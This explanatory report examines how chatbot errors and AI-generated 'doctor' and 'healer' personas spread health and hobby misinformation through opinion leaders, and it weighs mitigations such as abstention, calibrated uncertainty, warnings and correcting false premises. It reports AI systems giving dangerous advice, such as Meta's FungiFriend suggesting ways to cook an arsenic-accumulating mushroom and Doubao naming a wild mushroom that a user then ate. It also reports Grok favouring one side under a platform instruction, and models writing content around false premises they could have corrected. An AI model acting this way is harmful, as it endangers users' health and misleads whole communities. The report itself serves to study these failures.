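Suppose a group's average opinion is 0.40, the AI's fixed point is 0.70, m is 0.8 and λ is 0.2. The AI moves the opinion in each post a fifth of the way towards 0.70, so editing everyone's posts once raises the average opinion they express by 0.06. People then adjust their views to what they have read and write new posts, which the AI also edits.

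Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the opinions settle at a single equilibrium. They also work out how far the average moves if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. Their result, slightly rearranged, is

final shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.36, or about 2.2. The average rises by 0.13 and ends at 0.53, so a group that leaned against the idea now leans slightly in favour. The formula resembles the one for R because each round carries forward a fixed fraction of the previous shift, here 64%. The multiplier exceeds 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If people give their starting opinions at least half the weight, the final shift is smaller than the one-off shift.

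For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, using edits they measured from the Gemma model. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. It was greatest when people weren't stubborn and the two sides were almost equal at the start. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

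The formula assumes that everyone has the same total influence, so it leaves out opinion leaders. An AI's bias can therefore build up in a group that has no leaders. The Twitter network includes popular accounts, but the simulations don't show how much those accounts add to the spread of the bias. A leader who edits all her posts with AI would presumably spread its bias further than an ordinary member would.

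The bias can also depend on the instructions a platform gives its model. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the model Grok, on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. Without a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A similar instruction could affect explanations of health posts in many communities at once, though the study tested only posts about abortion.

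All of this work concerns opinions on contested issues, which have no agreed right answer. It applies less well to factual errors. A group's confidence in a supplement might drift in the way the equations describe, because followers can't easily tell whether it works. The equations fit the copper medicine less well because they have no term for evidence from outside the network, such as shrimp dying in a tank.

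## Documented cases in hobby and health communities

Fully documenting the shrimp moderator's mistake would require her conversation with the chatbot, her forum post, and evidence that members believed it or treated their tanks. The conversation is private unless she publishes it, and the tanks are in people's homes. The best-documented published case, which is about rain, is one of the few that come close to having all three kinds of evidence.

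### Influencers who repeated a chatbot's errors

Shay Myers runs a produce company in Parma, Idaho, and has more than 420,000 followers on TikTok. Growing Produce's *AI Gets It Wrong?* reports that he had ChatGPT write an article to go with one of his videos and published it without checking it. The ChatGPT article falsely stated that ten inches of rain had fallen on Parma and damaged thousands of acres. Myers apologised on LinkedIn and explained in a video what had happened.

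He admitted the first two steps, that the model made the error and that he posted it. There is less evidence for the third step. Growing Produce, a trade magazine, reports that the post confused people who saw it, but not how many believed it or whether anyone acted on it, for example by looking for another supplier.

Myers didn't need expertise to catch this error, because anyone in Parma could have spotted it. But a leader can only filter an answer that he reads. Myers's local knowledge helped afterwards, because he recognised the mistake and could correct it with authority. A nutrition influencer who posts the wrong dose of a herbal extract might never find out. The known cases are therefore likely to be ones where the leader could easily see the error, and these may not be the most harmful.

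The science channel Kurzgesagt described a less direct case in an October 2025 video (transcript: InfoCaptor, *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*). Its team had used AI tools to collect facts about brown dwarfs, objects heavier than planets but too light to shine like stars. According to WordSpike's summary of the video, more than 80% of the material was solid, but some of the rest was invented. A few weeks later, the team found a brown dwarf video from a fairly new channel. The video had hundreds of thousands of views and contained all the claims Kurzgesagt had flagged as unreliable.

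If the new channel used a similar AI tool, the same errors reached two opinion leaders and only one stopped them. WordSpike reports that Kurzgesagt spends about 100 hours on research and checking for each video, with two or three fact-checkers and up to three outside experts. Few hobby channels could do that much checking. However, Kurzgesagt inferred the other channel's use of AI from the finished video and didn't see any of its chats with an AI tool. Both channels could also have picked up the errors from the same web page. The view count shows that the claims reached people, but not that viewers believed them.

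A better-known case involves AI use but no documented error. Hank Green has made educational videos for nearly 20 years and has about 32 million subscribers across his YouTube channels. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m mortified’* that fans noticed the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in one of his videos and suspected that a chatbot had written the script. Green replied that he had said the phrase spontaneously but had used ChatGPT for research. He later wrote that he had relied on it too heavily, and he paused videos on his personal channel.

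The fans reacted to a phrase that sounded like a chatbot, regardless of whether the video was accurate. They wouldn't have noticed a wrong dose stated in plain language. Their anger may lead some influencers to use AI less, but it also gives others a reason to hide that they use it, which would make errors harder to trace.

Page Center's *Can you actually trust AI?* describes interviews with ten influencers who discuss politics. Most said they avoided AI because it threatened their credibility and rarely sounded like them, and many said they checked their facts to keep their followers' trust. Ten self-reports are weak evidence, and the larger surveys of creators found much more AI use. The same project examined posts from US presidential campaigns and found misinformation in 14% of the AI content. That doesn't show whether the AI introduced the false claims or the influencers asked for them.

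Errors can also pass from an opinion leader to an AI model. Kennedy (2025), in *How Margaret Sullivan's erroneous slip of the tongue*, describes how the media critic Margaret Sullivan wrongly said on a podcast that the owner of the *Los Angeles Times* had attended Donald Trump's second inauguration. AI output then briefly presented her error as fact. The case doesn't show the error returning to a community.

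Harm is easier to document when the person asked the chatbot directly. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports one such allegation. Someone who sues over a chatbot's advice can produce the conversation as evidence, but a follower who falls ill after watching a video has only the video and may not know that a chatbot was involved. The shortage of complete cases is therefore weak evidence of how often influencers repeat model errors. Some complete cases may also exist in old forum threads that no journalist has read.

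### Meta's chatbot in a mushroom group

In November 2024, Meta added a chatbot called FungiFriend to the Northeast Mushroom Identification & Discussion group on Facebook, which had 13,500 members. Beginners often used the group to ask about mushrooms they had found. One member asked the chatbot how to cook *Sarcosphaera coronaria*. People once considered this species edible, but it accumulates arsenic and has killed at least one person. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group Immediately Gives Tips* reports that the chatbot called it "edible but rare" and mentioned sautéing it in butter, adding it to soups or stews, and pickling it.

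The chatbot attributed these methods to "some enthusiasts", and the attribution may well be accurate. People used to eat this species, so the model could have learned more from old guidebooks and recipes about cooking it than about the arsenic in it. If so, the problem was outdated text rather than too little text.

A moderator told 404 Media, a technology news site, that Meta had added the chatbot automatically and that "we are most certainly removing it from here". The first step is therefore documented, at least by the member's account, but the second never happened. The group's leaders moved to remove the chatbot instead of repeating its error. 404 Media doesn't report that anyone ate the mushroom, and the member, who already knew its Latin name, may only have been testing the chatbot.

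Rick Claypool, a forager who works for Public Citizen, pointed out that when someone gives bad advice in a public thread, several other members may correct it. Conversations with the chatbot were private, so the moderators might not have seen its next wrong answer. Claypool expected it to attract beginners who were afraid of asking a stupid question, and on phones the chatbot was the first option in the group. The moderators could remove it from their group, but they can't stop members from asking another chatbot while foraging.

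### Books by authors who may not exist

Sellers of AI-generated books can reach beginners before they know any of a hobby's opinion leaders. Mary Mangan, the librarian of a lace-making group in New England, told 404 Media that lace makers know and trust their designers, but that newcomers can't tell who is trustworthy until they have spent time in the community.

Karen Bovard-Sayre, who has published several books on lace techniques, found 36 books on lace and tatting (a way of making lace from small knots) that seemed to be AI-generated, many of them for beginners. In a video, she used one to show the mistakes and warning signs, such as references to a "video" in a printed book. The textile historian Elena Kanagy-Loux noticed the problem when a student showed her an Amazon page that suggested strange lace books. She now tells her students to buy from independent lace suppliers.

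It is often hard to prove that AI wrote a particular book. The eBay description of one lace book nearly proved it, because it included an error message about the response reaching the model's length limit. For most of the other books, the evidence is bad pictures, repetitive text and an unknown author. Amazon removed five of the six listings that 404 Media asked about.

Some buyers did try to learn from these books. One beginner's guide had written instructions but no diagrams, and a reviewer said of it, "I am more confused now than before". Her review is evidence that the book failed her, though she had apparently realized that it was part of the problem.

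Misinformation in a foraging book can do more damage. 404 Media's *‘Life or Death’* reports that the New York Mycological Society warned about AI-generated mushroom guides on Amazon. 404 Media ran the descriptions and sample pages of several books through ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and some scored between 85% and 100%. Such tools can mistake human writing for AI, so these scores are weak evidence by themselves.

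The evidence about the authors is stronger. "Dr. Kimberly Thorpe" published 37 books on nutrition and health within several months. Her biography claimed a doctorate, but the University of California, Davis, found no record of a graduate with that name. This undermines the expertise a beginner would be relying on, though it doesn't prove that AI wrote the books. Amazon deleted three of the suspected books after 404 Media asked about them.

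404 Media found no one who had been poisoned by following one of these guides. Beginners also misidentify mushrooms without AI. Before the AI books appeared, members of the mycological society happened to meet people gathering a deadly species in a New York state park, and explained how to tell it from an edible lookalike.

### Crochet and knitting patterns

AI-generated craft patterns reach beginners in much the same way. Plagiarism Today's *The AI Invasion of Knitting and Crochet* explains that a model predicts likely instructions without checking that they work together. Each row of a pattern depends on the number of stitches in the row before, so a pattern can look normal line by line and still be impossible to make. Human designers usually find such mistakes by making the item.

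That explanation seems to date from 2025. A current model could check the stitch counts by running a short program, but a seller who uploads hundreds of patterns has little reason to ask for that. Most patterns cost well under $20, so few buyers request a refund.

Beginners may blame themselves for a bad pattern, according to Plagiarism Today. Some sellers encourage this, according to the craft blog KnitHacker, often replying to one-star reviews by saying that the buyer lacks skill. An experienced crocheter will probably dismiss such a reply, but a beginner might believe it and delete the review. Making the item still exposes the error, but the beginners most likely to buy the pattern are also the least able to tell that the pattern is at fault.

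KnitHacker published a checklist for spotting fake patterns and updated it in April 2026. One example is a crochet eagle pattern from a shop less than three months old. The shop's enthusiastic reviews had no photos of finished projects, and buyers reportedly received six pages of vague instructions. KnitHacker tells readers to check the age of the shop, the shape of the stitches, and whether anyone other than the designer has made the item.

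The last check is probably the best, because a photo of someone else's finished eagle is evidence about the pattern itself. The shop's age is weaker evidence, and relying on it hurts honest newcomers, because a designer with a month-old shop looks much like a scammer. KnitHacker writes that many knitters and crocheters now hesitate to buy patterns at all, so real designers lose sales even when nobody falls for a fake.

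In all of these hobby cases, opinion leaders warned people about errors instead of spreading them. This partly reflects how journalists find such stories. They hear from people who notice errors, such as the lace expert, but a teacher who unknowingly recommended a bad book has no reason to contact them.

### AI doctors on TikTok

Some of the apparent leaders in health communities are themselves AI-generated. In July 2026 the British digital marketing agency Hallam published an analysis of 1,198 TikTok videos. Its researchers opened a new account, entered 25 search terms on health, money, education, careers and public information, and examined the top videos for each. They judged 235 (19.6%) to be AI-generated or AI-assisted.

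The share was about 40% for the five health searches, but it varied a great deal.

| Search term | Videos with signs of AI use |
|---|---|
| Health tips | 84% |
| Fitness | 44% |
| Doctor advice | 28% |
| Nutrition tips | 24% |
| Mental health tips | 18% |

The 40% is the average of these five figures, and without "health tips" it would be 28.5%. If each search produced about 50 videos, the health results come from roughly 250 videos, chosen because TikTok ranked them highly. They fairly represent what a new user would have found with those searches, but not all health videos on the platform.

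Hallam's reviewers looked for signs such as synthetic voices, AI-style images, repetitive scripts and AI-generated music. A nurse's accurate video could count as AI content because of its soundtrack, while a nutrition influencer reading a chatbot's script on camera would probably not count. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about influencers who repeat model errors, and the reviewers didn't rate the videos' accuracy.

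Across all 25 searches, the AI videos averaged 36% fewer likes than the others but 9% more shares, which is about 1.7 times as many shares per like. Hallam takes the sharing as a sign that AI-generated advice may spread further than users realise. That is possible, but a few very popular videos can skew an average, and the figures aren't specific to health.

Hallam sells marketing services and used the report to advise brands on AI content, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. TikTok replied that the agency had a commercial motive and that its results did not describe the platform accurately, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. TikTok has a commercial interest too, and its reply doesn't identify a specific mistake. The report's more serious weakness is that reviewers judged the videos by eye, and Hallam doesn't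 report checking whether they agreed with each other.

The news coverage focused on AI-generated doctors. According to the patient safety site pslhub's summary of *The Guardian*'s story, most of the AI health videos came from accounts designed to resemble real doctors, but Hallam's results don't include a count of such accounts. Some of the AI-generated doctors repeated myths about cancer, such as the idea that sleeping next to a phone can cause it. Another promoted a supplement called "Hyalethinap Plus Pro Max", but Hallam found no trace of the product online.

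### Invented healers on Instagram

*From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, describes 250 AI-generated Instagram profiles behind such videos. The profiles gave unfounded health advice in seven languages and had more than 53 million followers in total. The characters include an "Amish herbalist" in the United States and a monk called Fray Lorenzo. Maldita.es found that most of the profiles were new that year and that their descriptions had the same structure, which suggests that they were made from templates.

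These characters imitate the traits Katz thought made someone a leader. A monk or a grandmother stands for certain values, a white coat suggests competence, and a million followers look like social standing. Some profiles had a blue check, which Meta offers as a sign that an account is authentic. Maldita.es' *Meta is giving its “verified” blue check to AI-generated “doctors” and “healers”* (2026) examined 25 profiles with the check, which had over five million followers and 389 million views in total. One was Baba Matryona, supposedly a healer from a Siberian village, who offered a cure for high blood pressure. Her profile linked to a drink powder on Amazon that had a disclaimer on its product page saying it was not intended to treat any disease.

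The 25 accounts used links that pay a commission on each sale. The person behind one account told Maldita.es that it was for sale for at least $30,000. If it sold, followers who trusted the healer would unknowingly take advice from a new owner. A forum moderator could also hand over her password, but long-standing members would probably notice that someone else was posting.

One operator can also run several personas, making it look as if several people agree. VerificaRTVE, the fact-checking team of Spain's public broadcaster, investigated three Instagram characters called Sofía, Eduardo and Paco. Polskie Radio's *Paco, Sofía and Eduardo don’t exist* (2026), an English version of VerificaRTVE's report, notes that all three posted an identical message about avocados. Sofía and Eduardo both recommended putting onion on the soles of the feet, and the websites selling their books listed the same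 postal and email addresses. Independent leaders can repeat the same chatbot's error by accident, but here the agreement seems to have been manufactured.

The follower totals don't measure how many people these accounts persuaded. Some people follow several of the profiles, and some followers may be fake. The views are also spread over many videos. Maldita.es (2026) counted 1,046 AI-generated health channels on YouTube with about 1.84 billion views across more than 96,400 videos, an average of around 19,000 views per video.

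### Evidence that followers believed the personas

The clearest example of someone believing AI-generated misinformation involves "Dr. John Valentine", an AI-generated man in surgical scrubs with more than 1.3 million followers. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on him in January 2026. In one video he claimed that soaking the feet in hydrogen peroxide resets the immune system overnight. A relative sent the video to Taylor Coffman, who has a rare disease and writes about health. When Coffman objected, the relative replied, "this is a doctor and you're not".

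The relative believed that Valentine was a doctor and took his word over that of a real person they knew. Li and Shi found the opposite in their experiment, where advice from friends and family was more persuasive than advice from doctors or influencers. Valentine's apparent medical degree may have mattered more here because Coffman was contradicting the advice, whereas each participant in the experiment heard from only one source. One exchange isn't enough to confirm this, and Indicator doesn't report whether the relative tried the foot bath.

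Comments provide weaker evidence about more people. According to VerificaRTVE, some comments under Sofía's videos suggest that users thought she was real and had tried her remedies. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), a later investigation of 232 Facebook accounts, quotes the comment "Thank you for your advice, doctor" from a video with more than 19,000 views that claimed four fruits starve cancer cells. Many other users posted only the word "NATURAL" because the video promised an e-book to anyone who did, so those comments don't show that they believed the claim about cancer. Operators can also write comments themselves.

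All the 29 Spanish-language Facebook profiles that posed as doctors published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% published unsupported claims about cancer. The people most likely to search for such claims may already be ill. If one of them delayed treatment because of a video, their medical record would probably include the delay but not the video.

### Why personas are a different route

The shrimp moderator repeats an AI model's error because she doesn't notice it. But the operator of a synthetic persona often starts with something to sell and uses AI to produce both the claim and the persona that makes it, so there may be no honest leader to train in fact-checking.

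Many of the accounts were clearly commercial. Factchequeado's *Doctors, quacks, and healers* (2026) reports that 82% of 50 Spanish-language Instagram profiles tried to sell something. In a separate group of 25 accounts posing as doctors, 64% sold products with supposed health benefits but no medical authorisation, according to Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026). 404 Media reports that one man who taught others to make such videos called elderly health "an extremely profitable niche".

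Sumter monitored 150 AI-generated medical YouTube channels aimed at older people and, in *This is Medical Advice*, describes prompts that instructed the model to lie. These prompts are better evidence of intent than a profit motive, which doesn't prove that an operator knows the claims are false. The resulting falsehoods aren't model errors, because the operator asked for them.

Other operators may not care whether the advice is true. McGill University's website describes a YouTube channel for older adults that has 321,000 subscribers, sells nothing and earns money from attention. Its operator could publish the model's output without reading it, much as Myers did, though Myers corrected his mistake. Some of the falsehoods on such channels are probably ordinary model errors, which a more accurate model would reduce.

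Vitality Sphere, a network with millions of followers, posted AI-generated videos in which a cartoon broccoli boxed while a narrator praised its effect on cancer. The network credited its content to "Dr. Kim Bado". Indicator and the German broadcaster NDR found that a real physician was using the name as a pseudonym. He heads a department of obstetrics and gynaecology, so he has medical training, but cancer nutrition is a different subject. Confirming that he was a real doctor would not have told followers whether the videos' claims were true.

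Scammers can also copy a leader whom people already trust. EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’* describes a supplement advertisement made with AI-manipulated footage of Karan Rajan, a British surgeon with 5.3 million TikTok followers. Full Fact's *Revealed* reports that fake videos showed a real professor, David Taylor-Robinson, talking about the menopause, which isn't his field. Rajan's followers have watched him for years, so a convincing copy benefits from trust that an invented doctor would have to earn. But Rajan can tell them that the advertisement is fake, whereas Dr. Valentine isn't based on a real person who could object.

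### Doctors' views on where misinformation comes from

In an August 2026 survey by the Physicians Foundation, 31% of US physicians said misinformation influenced their patients a great deal, up from 24% in 2025. The physicians blamed social media much more than chatbots, according to TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026).

| Source | Physicians who said it contributes often |
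|---|---|
| Social media | 85% |
| Influencers | 74% |
| Word of mouth | 74% |
| News coverage | 58% |
| Search engines | 57% |
| AI | About a third |

When the physicians had to choose the biggest source, 48% named social media and only 3% named AI chatbots. TechTarget concludes that AI isn't driving the rise. However, 49% said AI sometimes contributes, and more than four-fifths in total thought it played at least some part.

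A doctor usually learns where the patient heard a claim, but not where the influencer got it. Suppose a doctor hears 20 false claims from patients, who heard 15 from influencers, four from friends and one from a chatbot. If the influencers had taken five of their claims from chatbots, AI would be behind six of the 20, but the doctor would count only one. The survey could therefore be right about where patients heard claims and still miss the model errors behind them. Most patients would also describe an AI-generated doctor on TikTok as social media, and many wouldn't know that AI was involved.

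Patients may also be more willing to mention a video than a private chat, or they may describe a chatbot's answer as something they "read online". The categories overlap, because influencers are usually on social media. Doctors also read the news, so their answers may partly reflect what they have heard about misinformation in general.

Surveys like this are good evidence of what doctors encounter and worry about. If the foundation asked similar groups in both years, the increase also suggests that false claims come up more often in appointments, or at least that doctors notice them more. The survey can't show which source caused a patient's belief, but it is consistent with Shine and Minehan's finding that popular influencers publish a lot of nutrition misinformation.

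### Which steps each case documents

| Case | A model erred | A leader repeated it | Followers believed or acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers's storm article | Yes, as he admitted | Yes, without checking it | Readers were confused, with no record of action |
| Brown dwarf video | Yes, in Kurzgesagt's own research | Probably | Unknown, despite many views |
| Green's research | No error reported | Unknown | Unknown |
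| Mushroom chatbot | Yes, as a member reported | No, moderators said they would remove it | No report of anyone eating the mushroom |
| Hobby books and patterns | Probably, since AI authorship is mostly an inference | No, experts warned others | Some buyers used them and were confused |
| Synthetic health personas | Sometimes, but some operators wanted false claims | The persona took the leader's place | One clear case of belief, and comments that suggest more |

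## Making models more cautious

A developer can try to stop an error before an influencer sees it. When the nutrition influencer asked about the herbal extract, the chatbot could have declined to give a dose, given one but said it was unsure, or linked to a page with the right one. If she had supplied the wrong dose herself, it could have corrected her before writing the script. All four measures act on the first step, from the model to the person asking. Most of the experiments measure what that person thinks, so they provide little direct evidence about followers.

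### Abstaining when confidence is low

A model needs some measure of its confidence before it can abstain sensibly. One method is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. If a chatbot gives five different doses of a shrimp medicine in ten attempts, it should probably say that it doesn't know.

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. For example, if a chatbot is well calibrated on questions about aquarium medicines and answers 100 of them with 80% confidence, about 20 of those answers will be wrong.

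| Confidence | Questions | Right if it answers | Wrong if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |

If the chatbot answers every question, it makes 26 errors. The developer can reduce that number by making it abstain when its confidence is below a set minimum, but some of the answers it withholds would have been right.

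| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Errors | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| 50% | 90 | 18 | 2 |
| 80% | 70 | 8 | 12 |
| 95% | 40 | 2 | 36 |

The first increase is a bargain, because it removes eight errors and costs two right answers. The last one removes six errors and costs 24 right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, a chatbot with confidence p should answer only when

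p > c × (1 − p), or equivalently p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model needs a confidence of at least c/(1 + c) for answering to be worthwhile. This minimum is 50% when c is 1 and 90% when c is 9, as with the one-point and nine-point penalties for wrong test answers. For a question about a wild mushroom that someone plans to eat, c might be 10,000, and the minimum would be 99.99%.

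Models differ in how they handle this trade-off, and Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer more readily than Claude Fable 5.1. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which instructions alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering any question they should have declined. But the two models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and both models date from 2024, so the exact rate means little for current models.

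Abstention works badly against popular myths. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and with confidence. Suppose the chatbot has learned a forum myth that covers the ten hardest questions, and gives those answers with 95% confidence instead of 20%. If it answers only when it is at least 95% confident, it now makes ten errors instead of two. Asking it again wouldn't help, because it would repeat the same wrong answers. A model can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on a niche topic such as shrimp.

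A model can sometimes answer part of a question instead of refusing all of it. The same review describes a method that splits a draft into separate claims, estimates the model's confidence in each, and removes the doubtful ones. For the herbal extract, the chatbot could have kept the sentence about small trials and left out the dose. The influencer would then have had to find the dose elsewhere, and the bottle was probably the easiest place to look.

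### Stating uncertainty

A model can also give its best answer with a confidence level. This withholds fewer correct answers than abstention, but it helps only if that level is lower when the answer is wrong.

*MRI-Eval* (2026) tested four models on the physics and operation of MRI scanners and checked the wording of 5,460 answers for hedging. Hedging predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance. Asking models to state their confidence as a number may not help either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

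In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people using a model to answer medical questions, some participants said the model's stated certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers, so they relied on it less. That reaction is sensible, but it means poor hedges can lead people to ignore good ones.

### How often models attach medical warnings

Studies seem to disagree about how often AI models add warnings to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. But in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) found that 97% of 908 answers from four models available in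 2025 included advice to consult a professional.

The two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model is not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor. Their 2022 figure also comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models seem to have mostly stopped describing their own limits, but they still advise people to see a doctor.

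A more recent audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), counted both kinds of warning in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. A model classified 85% of the answers as recommending a professional and 11% as including a not-a-doctor disclaimer. Human coders agreed only moderately about what counts as recommending a professional, and they identified it in 74% of a sample of 200 answers, somewhat less often than the model did.

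Flathers and colleagues wrote each case from three points of view: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. The table shows the results for some of the newer models.

| Model | Recommended a professional, clinician asking | Recommended a professional, patient asking | Not-a-doctor disclaimer, clinician asking | Not-a-doctor disclaimer, patient asking |
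|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 43% | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 99% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54% | 93% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 100% | 7% | 40% |

Across all 41 models, the share that recommended a professional was 95% for patients and relatives and 66% for clinicians. Models also gave clinicians more dosing information. When they mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a drug for binge eating, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 answers to clinicians and only 4 of 265 answers to everyone else.

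Giving fewer warnings and more numbers is reasonable if the user is a clinician, but a chatbot usually can't check. A nutrition influencer who writes like a professional may therefore get a less cautious answer than her followers would to the same question. The audit didn't include influencers. Its clinicians also wrote in clinical shorthand, so it's unclear whether the models responded to the stated role or to the style.

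Warnings may also be rarer when the user uploads a picture. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain, disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers to questions with images. If the same is true outside medicine, foragers who send photos could get fewer warnings than those who describe their finds in words.

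### Whether people heed warnings

The way a chatbot talks can undermine its warnings. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 adults who thought they were trying out a new health assistant. The assistant followed a script containing false claims. One, according to Penn State's report on the experiment, was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

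*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vek, describes a study in which some participants used a chatty version of an assistant and others used a plainer one. The chatty version greeted people, remembered details from earlier in the conversation and displayed its replies letter by letter. Participants found it less like a machine but no more accurate, yet they trusted it more, even when its claims were absurd.

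Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the answers. Some had no way to check, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had an optional button for checking it, and some had to press the button to continue. Pressing the button reduced trust, but the icon alone did not. Only 61 of the 122 people with the optional button pressed it.

People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, though that can't explain the results for people who were required to check. A bigger limitation is that the experiment tested checking only when the assistant was wrong, so it can't show whether checking would help people tell a good answer from a bad one.

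More detailed warnings do reduce trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran an experiment with 500 US adults. A group of 384 read a series of cards, each explaining one risk of language models with an example conversation. The other 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below the chat. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations.

Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who didn't, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than cards about general risks. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a model (3.85 compared with 3.97, not a significant difference), though people who knew more about AI did become more confident.

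Lower trust is useful only if people become more doubtful of wrong answers than of right ones. This experiment didn't measure that difference. Someone who trusts every answer a little less may reject a correct dose as readily as an incorrect one. Participants also couldn't skip a card for the first five seconds, whereas a real user can ignore a warning. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people stop noticing warnings that appear on every answer and may take them as a sign that the system is honest.

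### The Doubao mushroom case

In June 2026, a Chinese user reportedly fell ill after eating mushrooms that the chatbot Doubao had identified from a photo. Luo's (2026) *Beijing News* report, *抖音副总裁李亮回应“豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒”*, gives the response of Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, which runs Doubao.

Li said colleagues had contacted the user, who had picked the mushrooms in a residential compound. Doubao identified them as shaggy ink caps, which are edible. According to Li, it also warned that this species is very easy to confuse with a highly toxic one and that a picture can't rule out toxic lookalikes, and it strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild.

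If this account is accurate, the warning failed even though it was very explicit and appeared in the same answer as the identification. The user had asked what the mushroom was, and the answer named an edible mushroom. A model that declined to identify it would have given the same reasons for caution without the name.

The evidence has several gaps. The wording of the warning comes from the company, which has an interest in showing that it warned the user. Luo's report doesn't include the user's account or identify the species eaten. The OECD incident listing *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* adds that the user suffered acute kidney failure, but a machine wrote that summary, and Luo's report doesn't mention kidney failure.

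One poisoning also can't show how often such warnings fail. If 1,000 people got the same warning and 999 threw their mushrooms away, only the one who ate them would make the news. Some people would eat wild mushrooms without any chatbot. In *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒*, a *Zhejiang Daily* commentary, Dong (2026) notes that wild mushrooms poisoned 12 people in Shenzhen within two weeks that year.

Dong also explains why better image recognition may not be enough. China has more than 500 species of poisonous mushroom, their appearance changes with age, light and soil, and specialists sometimes need a microscope to tell them apart. Because a photo can lack the information needed to identify a mushroom, a cautious model should decline to name one for someone who might eat it, however good its image recognition.

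This case involved no opinion leader. If a foraging influencer had received the same answer, she could have posted the photo and the name without the warning, leaving her followers with less information than the Doubao user had.

### Links that users can check

A link lets the user compare the answer with its source, but this helps only if the user opens it and the source is reliable, and neither is certain. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which 63 of 297 people used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 cross-checked what they read, while 30 followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines or social media, though they are rough because they come from only 63 users.

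Checking sources doesn't always help people spot errors. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, researchers planted two false statements about symptoms and recovery in ChatGPT's answers and gave participants outside sources to check the answers against. Many participants still believed both statements. The error can also come from the source, as it did with the clinic pages that Simon Fraser University reported on.

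Broken or irrelevant links led some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* to realise that the model had made something up. A link to a real page on roughly the right subject gives no such warning. The chatbot's link to a review article about the herb may have reassured the influencer, even if the dose in the article was for a different form of the herb.

A more specific link would help more. If the chatbot had quoted the sentence containing the dose, the words "dried herb" would have been next to the number. She could then have spotted the mistake in seconds, without reading the article.

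### Correcting a false premise before drafting

Influencers often ask a model to draft content rather than answer a question. To correct a false premise in such a request, the model has to identify and check the factual claims, tell the user which are wrong, and write the draft with those claims corrected. For example, if an influencer asks for a script recommending 1,500 milligrams of a herbal extract, but that dose is for the dried herb, the model points this out and writes the script with the dose for the extract or without a dose.

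Models seem to correct false claims less reliably than their knowledge would allow. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) finds that ordinary task requests suppress corrections. The researchers hid false claims in instructions, such as a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019 (the actual year was 2023). A model that would give the right year if asked may still write about 2019 when the year is only background to a task. This is a different problem from calibration, because the model can know the fact and still not use it.

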